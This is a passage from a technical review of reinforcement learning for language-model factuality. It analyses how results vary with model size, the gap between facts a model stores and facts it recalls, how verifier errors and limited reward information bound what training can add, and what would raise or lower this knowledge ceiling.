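| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.4 → 16.2 | 45.1 → 38.1 | 9.5 → 45.7 |
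| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.4 → 17.3 | 49.0 → 50.4 | 12.6 → 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 27.1 → 18.2 | 56.2 → 58.2 | 16.7 → 23.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.1 → 21.5 | 47.0 → 48.9 | 7.9 → 29.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 → 19.4 | 48.8 → 56.6 | 7.7 → 24.0 |

The Qwen2.5 results are close to what suppression would produce. Wrong answers fell by 29 points at 3B, 21 at 7B and 9 at 32B, and all three models ended with similar error rates. The 3B model also lost 7 points of correct answers, while the other two gained slightly. Wrong answers fell by about the same amount in both Llama models, but correct answers rose by 7.8 points at 8B and only 1.9 at 3B.

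### Other differences between the runs

The models in these comparisons rarely differ only in size. Every study except TruthRL and CorVer compares sizes within a single model family or uses just two models. Most of the models come from the Qwen series, whose developers don't publish the training data. If a 14B model was trained on more encyclopedic text than the others in its family, or had a better final round of training, the result would look like an effect of size.

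Using the same settings for every model can also make a comparison unfair. Yang and colleagues kept the learning rate, number of passes and penalty the same throughout, but a learning rate that suits a 7B model may be too high or too low for a 72B model. That might be why the 14B and 32B models finished almost level, at about 42%. Choosing settings separately for each model avoids this problem, but then the settings can vary along with size, as the penalty did in Fan and colleagues' experiment. The best comparison would try several settings at every size, with several runs of each, but this would take a lot of compute.

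The verifier matters more as the trained model grows. Yang and colleagues judged short answers with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which was also the largest model they trained. This is probably not a serious problem, because the judge sees the reference answer and only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. A claim verifier has a harder job, because it has no reference answer. Chen and colleagues used a 70B verifier to train an 8B model, and *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* used a 32B verifier to train 4B and 8B models. A 70B model trained with either verifier would be graded by a model no stronger than itself.

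Verifiers that rely on their own knowledge are more exposed to this problem. Fan and colleagues argue that a judge trained on much the same text as the model it checks may lack the same facts, and so accept the same errors. In one of their examples, GPT-4o-mini accepted the claim that the ZIP code of Ronkonkoma, New York, is 11777. The correct code is 11779, and the false pairing never appeared in the Wikipedia index. KLCF's truthfulness model is a fine-tuned copy of the model in training, so the 32B model had a larger verifier than the 7B model. Some of the 32B model's gain in precision may therefore come from better verdicts.

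The largest model in these long-answer experiments has 32 billion parameters. The 72B result comes from short answers, so it is weak evidence about whether a claim verifier would make a model of that size more forthcoming or more cautious.

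## Where the knowledge ceiling lies

How far a claim verifier could improve a model's recall depends on how many facts the model stores but doesn't state. For a given set of facts, let s be the share the model stores and a the share it states correctly when asked. If training only improves access, recall can't rise above s. This is the knowledge ceiling, and the room for improvement is s − a. If training also stores new facts that make up a share g of the set, the ceiling moves up:

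$$\text{recall after training}\;\le\;s+g$$

The ceiling limits recall but not precision. A model that stores very little can still be precise if it outputs only high-confidence claims. The ceiling also depends on which facts are being considered. The same model might store nearly every national capital but almost no founding dates of small museums.

### Why sampling underestimates what a model stores

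One way to estimate s is to sample many answers to each question and find the share of questions with at least one correct answer, which is pass@k at a large k. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues drew 1,000 answers per question, and at least one was correct for 44% of the questions. For another 9%, no sampled answer was correct, but their classifier picked out the correct answer. If those additional facts count as stored, s is about 53%, and sampling missed about a sixth of it.

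Drawing more samples would help very little. When Mistral-7B answered questions about who wrote particular books, the last 200 of its 1,000 answers added only 0.003 to the total probability covered. Those answers were almost always repeats or ones to which the model assigned extremely low probability.

Lucky guesses raise the pass@k estimate, but these questions were about facts that are hard to guess, such as a person's spouse or a musician's record label. For such questions, pass@k is best read as a lower estimate of what the model stores. So when the pass@k curves of trained and untrained models converge, as Yang and colleagues found, they may do so well below the ceiling.

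### Separating storage from recall

Calderon and colleagues get closer to s by recreating the conditions in which a model probably learned a fact. One of their Wikipedia passages describes the Scottish band Love and Money, names three of its founders, and stops just before the bassist's name. A model that supplies "Bobby Paterson" in most attempts has stored the fact. To count as recalling it, the model must also connect Paterson and the band without the passage, when asked in both directions and with each question worded two ways.

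The researchers built the test from 10,000 Wikipedia pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose facts that are hard to guess and don't change over time, wrote the questions, and used Google Search to discard any with more than one right answer. The 13 models then answered each question eight times with reasoning and eight times without, but the storage test counts only the answers without reasoning. The table gives results as percentages of the facts. The fourth column is s − a, and the last column shows how much of that difference remains when the model can reason before answering.

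| Model | Stored | Recalled directly | Room for improvement | Room left after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 13.4 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 32.5 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 40.2 | 32.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 40.2 | 31.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.8 | 43.5 | 39.3 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.8 | 41.1 | 42.7 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1 | 45.0 | 46.1 | 26.9 |
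| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 35.5 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 33.7 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 29.9 | 19.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2 | 73.2 | 24.0 | 11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5 | 66.4 | 31.1 | 18.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 25.9 | 10.9 |

Reasoning cut the recall failures of Gemini 3 Pro from 26% to 11% and those of GPT-5 from 34% to 12%. (The paper's introduction puts the starting figures slightly lower, at 25–33%.)

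As models grow, their failures shift from storage toward recall. Even with reasoning, Gemma 3 1B failed on almost every fact, and in 85% of cases it hadn't stored the fact. At 27B, storage failures fell to 23%, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. In GPT-5.2, recall failures made up more than 70% of the remaining errors.

A model might infer the missing part of a passage without having stored the fact, which would make s too high. Choosing hard-to-guess facts and banning reasoning reduce this risk but can't remove it. The opposite error seems rare, since in every model fewer than 0.5% of the facts failed the storage test but passed the recall questions without reasoning. Storage was still close to complete in the strongest models when the test required 99% correct answers instead of a majority.

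The standard for recall matters more because it is strict. GPT-5 correctly answered both wordings of the forward question for 82.9% of the facts it stored, and both wordings of the reverse question for 74%. For a user who asks only forward questions, the room for improvement is therefore about 16 points, not 34. The usual short-question tests are closer to this forward-only standard, so they probably leave less room for improvement than the table shows.

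Two further results support the view that the missing answers are in the weights. On multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder than the forward one, and for nine of the 13 models it was easier. The models could recognise the connection in reverse even though they struggled to produce it. Popularity also affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth, but it directly recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited pages and only 63.3% from the least visited. Reasoning added 20.1 points for the rare facts and 11.3 for the popular ones.

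This is encouraging for training, because much of what looks like ignorance of obscure subjects may be a failure to recall facts the model has stored. But the tested facts all come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in pretraining. A model that stores 98% of them could store far less of what appears only in local newspapers or specialist journals.

### Small models, large models

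A small model should reach its ceiling early because it has stored little knowledge. In the Gemma 3 series, perfect access to stored knowledge would raise the 1B model's score to 14% and the 27B model's to 76%. The room for improvement tripled between 1B and 12B, reaching 40 points, and was the same at 27B.

The room for improvement doesn't keep growing with model size. The strongest models had less room than the 12B model because they already missed few of the facts tested. With more obscure facts, the peak would presumably come at a larger size. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scaling doesn't necessarily improve recall, which fits the lack of change in room between 12B and 27B. Yet the share of stored facts that the Gemma models recalled directly rose from 6% at 1B to 47% at 27B, so the larger models were better at recall as well as storage.

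The gains from reinforcement learning loosely fit this picture. In the Qwen2.5 series, they were smallest at 7B and showed no steady trend in larger models. If Qwen2.5 resembles Gemma 3, this is roughly what we would expect from the table, though differences this small could be chance. A better test would use a 1B model, where the ceiling should leave almost nothing to gain, or facts obscure enough that a 72B model still has many left to recover.

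Training may not improve a model's recall even when there is room for improvement. The claim-verifier reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* didn't improve Qwen3-4B's or Qwen3-8B's recall on PopQA at all. Gemma 3 4B had 32 points of room, and there is no obvious reason why the two Qwen3 models should have had none. At these sizes, the kind of reward probably limited recall before the knowledge ceiling did.

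The way a model learned to reason may matter too. In models trained to reason, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, reasoning made correct answers more consistent across the eight attempts. The larger Gemma 3 models reasoned only because the prompt told them to. With reasoning, they answered more questions correctly some of the time but fewer correctly nearly every time. Calderon and colleagues suspect that using reasoning for recall takes dedicated training, but the two groups of models differ in too many other ways to be sure that training explains the difference.

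### SimpleQA, where almost nothing improved

On SimpleQA, where the ceiling is low, none of the training methods that Yang and colleagues tried moved their models of 7 to 8 billion parameters far from about 4–5% correct. The researchers attribute this to a lack of rewards, because GRPO can't reinforce correct answers that the models almost never produce.

The starting model also mattered in an experiment that trained a behaviour rather than facts. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), one version of Qwen3-8B initially had a 42.8% probability of showing the target behaviour, and reinforcement learning raised its match rate above 90%. Two other versions started at 0.0% and never learned the behaviour, even with a denser reward.

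But a lack of rewards can't fully explain the SimpleQA results, because a model can also improve by training on other questions. If training had corrected the model's answers to SimpleQA questions at even the 6–13% rate it achieved on the hardest Natural Questions, scores would have risen by roughly 6 to 12 points. Ma and Hewitt's model barely improved on SimpleQA either, although it received many rewards on TriviaQA. The most likely explanation is that these models never stored most of the answers.

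Larger models can still improve somewhat on SimpleQA. In *Thinking to Recall*, reasoning alone raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score. The limit on SimpleQA therefore applies to models of a certain size, and a much larger model trained in the same way might well improve.

### How much the verdicts could teach

The remaining question is the size of g, the share of facts that training could add. The following is a rough estimate of the upper limit, not a measurement. Chen and colleagues trained for one pass over about 4,000 prompts, with four answers to each. At about 40 claims per answer, the verifier gave at most

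$$4{,}000\times4\times40=640{,}000$$

yes-or-no verdicts. Each one carries at most one bit of information, the amount in the result of a fair coin toss.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge a model can hold. They trained small models from scratch on invented biographies, varied the number of people, and calculated the fewest bits that could encode what each model had learned. Models of many sizes and designs levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model can hold 16 billion bits, 25,000 times the information in all the verdicts.

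The verdicts usually carry less than a bit each. If a claim has a probability p of being supported, its verdict carries on average

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This reaches 1 only when p is one half. A guess at one of 500 equally likely founding years has p = 0.002, and its verdict carries about 0.02 bits. Being told "yes" would be very informative, but the verifier almost always says "no". Verdicts on the same claim in several answers also add nothing new.

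The model receives only one reward per answer, not the separate verdicts. The reward reflects roughly how many claims had support, but not which ones. With 40 independent claims that are each 50% likely to be supported, the number supported carries about 3.7 bits, compared with 40 bits for the separate verdicts. An all-or-nothing reward carries at most one bit. The table converts these totals into founding years at about 9 bits each, which is enough to pick one year out of 500, and leaves out the bits needed to store which institution the year belongs to.

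| | Bits | Equivalent in founding years |
|---|---|---|
| A separate verdict on every claim | 640,000 | 71,000 |
| One count of supported claims per answer | 59,000 | 6,600 |
| One yes or no per answer | 16,000 | 1,800 |
| Capacity of an 8B model at 2 bits per parameter | 16 billion | 1.8 billion |

Others have made similar counts for training on mathematics. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, allows one bit per sampled answer, or 320,000 bits for a run with 10,000 problems and 32 answers to each. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, by Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), also sets the limit at one bit per answer for yes-or-no rewards.

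Even 6,600 founding years is a high estimate, because it assumes the model turns every bit into a stored fact after seeing each prompt once. The models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach 2 bits per parameter, and stored about half as much after 100. A pretrained model may well need fewer exposures. Facts learned about the training subjects would also rarely help with test questions about other things. For practical purposes, g is close to zero, so the extra supported claims that Chen and colleagues found must come almost entirely from what the model already stored.

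A small amount of information can still change a model's behaviour a great deal. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train only 13 parameters (26 bytes) of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which raised its score on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of the same parameters reached 83%. At 9 bits each, 26 bytes could hold 23 founding years, so the improvement can't have come from storing the answers to thousands of problems.

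The same experiment with factual questions would be a good test of the access view. If training changed only a few bytes of a model and its TriviaQA score rose by several points, the gain could not have come from acquiring new knowledge, though the model might have learned only a style of answering.

The bit-counting argument has limits. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes it as puzzling that reinforcement learning works so well when each reward carries so little information. The count also covers only the information about the world that the model gets from the verdicts. It doesn't limit how much of its own text a model can memorise, so a small g for true facts doesn't rule out the stored falsehoods that Atmakuru and Goyal found.

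### What would raise the ceiling

The surest way to raise the ceiling is to use a larger model. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, which alone explained 91% of the variation. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number used for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B should therefore have a higher ceiling than its 3 billion active parameters suggest.

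Newer models didn't do noticeably better on these questions than older ones of the same size, although small models have quickly caught up with much larger predecessors on reasoning benchmarks. The estimated improvement was 0.13 percentage points a month, with a margin of error that included zero and extended to about four points a year. Since the questions measure what models state, neither storage nor access can have improved very much at a given size.

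Further pretraining could raise the ceiling without making the model larger. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7B model could store 14 billion bits, more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. At the same rate, Gemma 3 12B could store 24 billion bits, yet it stored only 64% of the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested. Either much of its capacity must be used for other things, or the facts must not have appeared often enough in its training data.

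The quality of the training text matters as well as the amount. When seven eighths of the text was junk, models that saw each useful fact 100 times stored about 20 times less of the useful material. Marking the useful text with a special token, as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, reduced the loss to a factor of two. Developers could therefore get a model of fixed size to store much more useful knowledge by repeating and labelling reliable sources.

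Reinforcement learning can raise the knowledge ceiling if the trainer adds correct answers to the ones the model samples, as GRIN does. A correct answer contains the fact itself, so a single founding year provides about 9 bits of information, compared with 0.02 bits from a verdict on a random guess.

### What would lower it

Verifier errors can put the effective ceiling below the share of facts the model has stored. The hand-checked error rates in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* imply that VeriScore accepted only about 75% of the true claims in the untrained model's answers. If it rejected a different quarter each time, the errors would mostly slow training. But if it keeps rejecting the same obscure facts, the model learns to leave them out. A model that stored 60% of some set of facts could then earn rewards for only 45%.

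A verifier can fail in the same way if it is too strict about wording. Yang and colleagues' models lost most of their gain with an exact-match reward.

Wrongly accepted claims do a different kind of damage, because any false ones among them could displace correct facts that the model had stored. If the verifier in Chen and colleagues' training run wrongly accepted claims as often as VeriScore did in the hand check, it counted more than 11,000 unsupported claims as supported.

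Compressing a trained model to run on cheaper hardware can also lower its knowledge ceiling. Allen-Zhu and Li found that storing each parameter in 8 bits did not reduce their models' capacity, even when the models held as much knowledge as they could. Storing each parameter in 4 bits cut capacity from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7.
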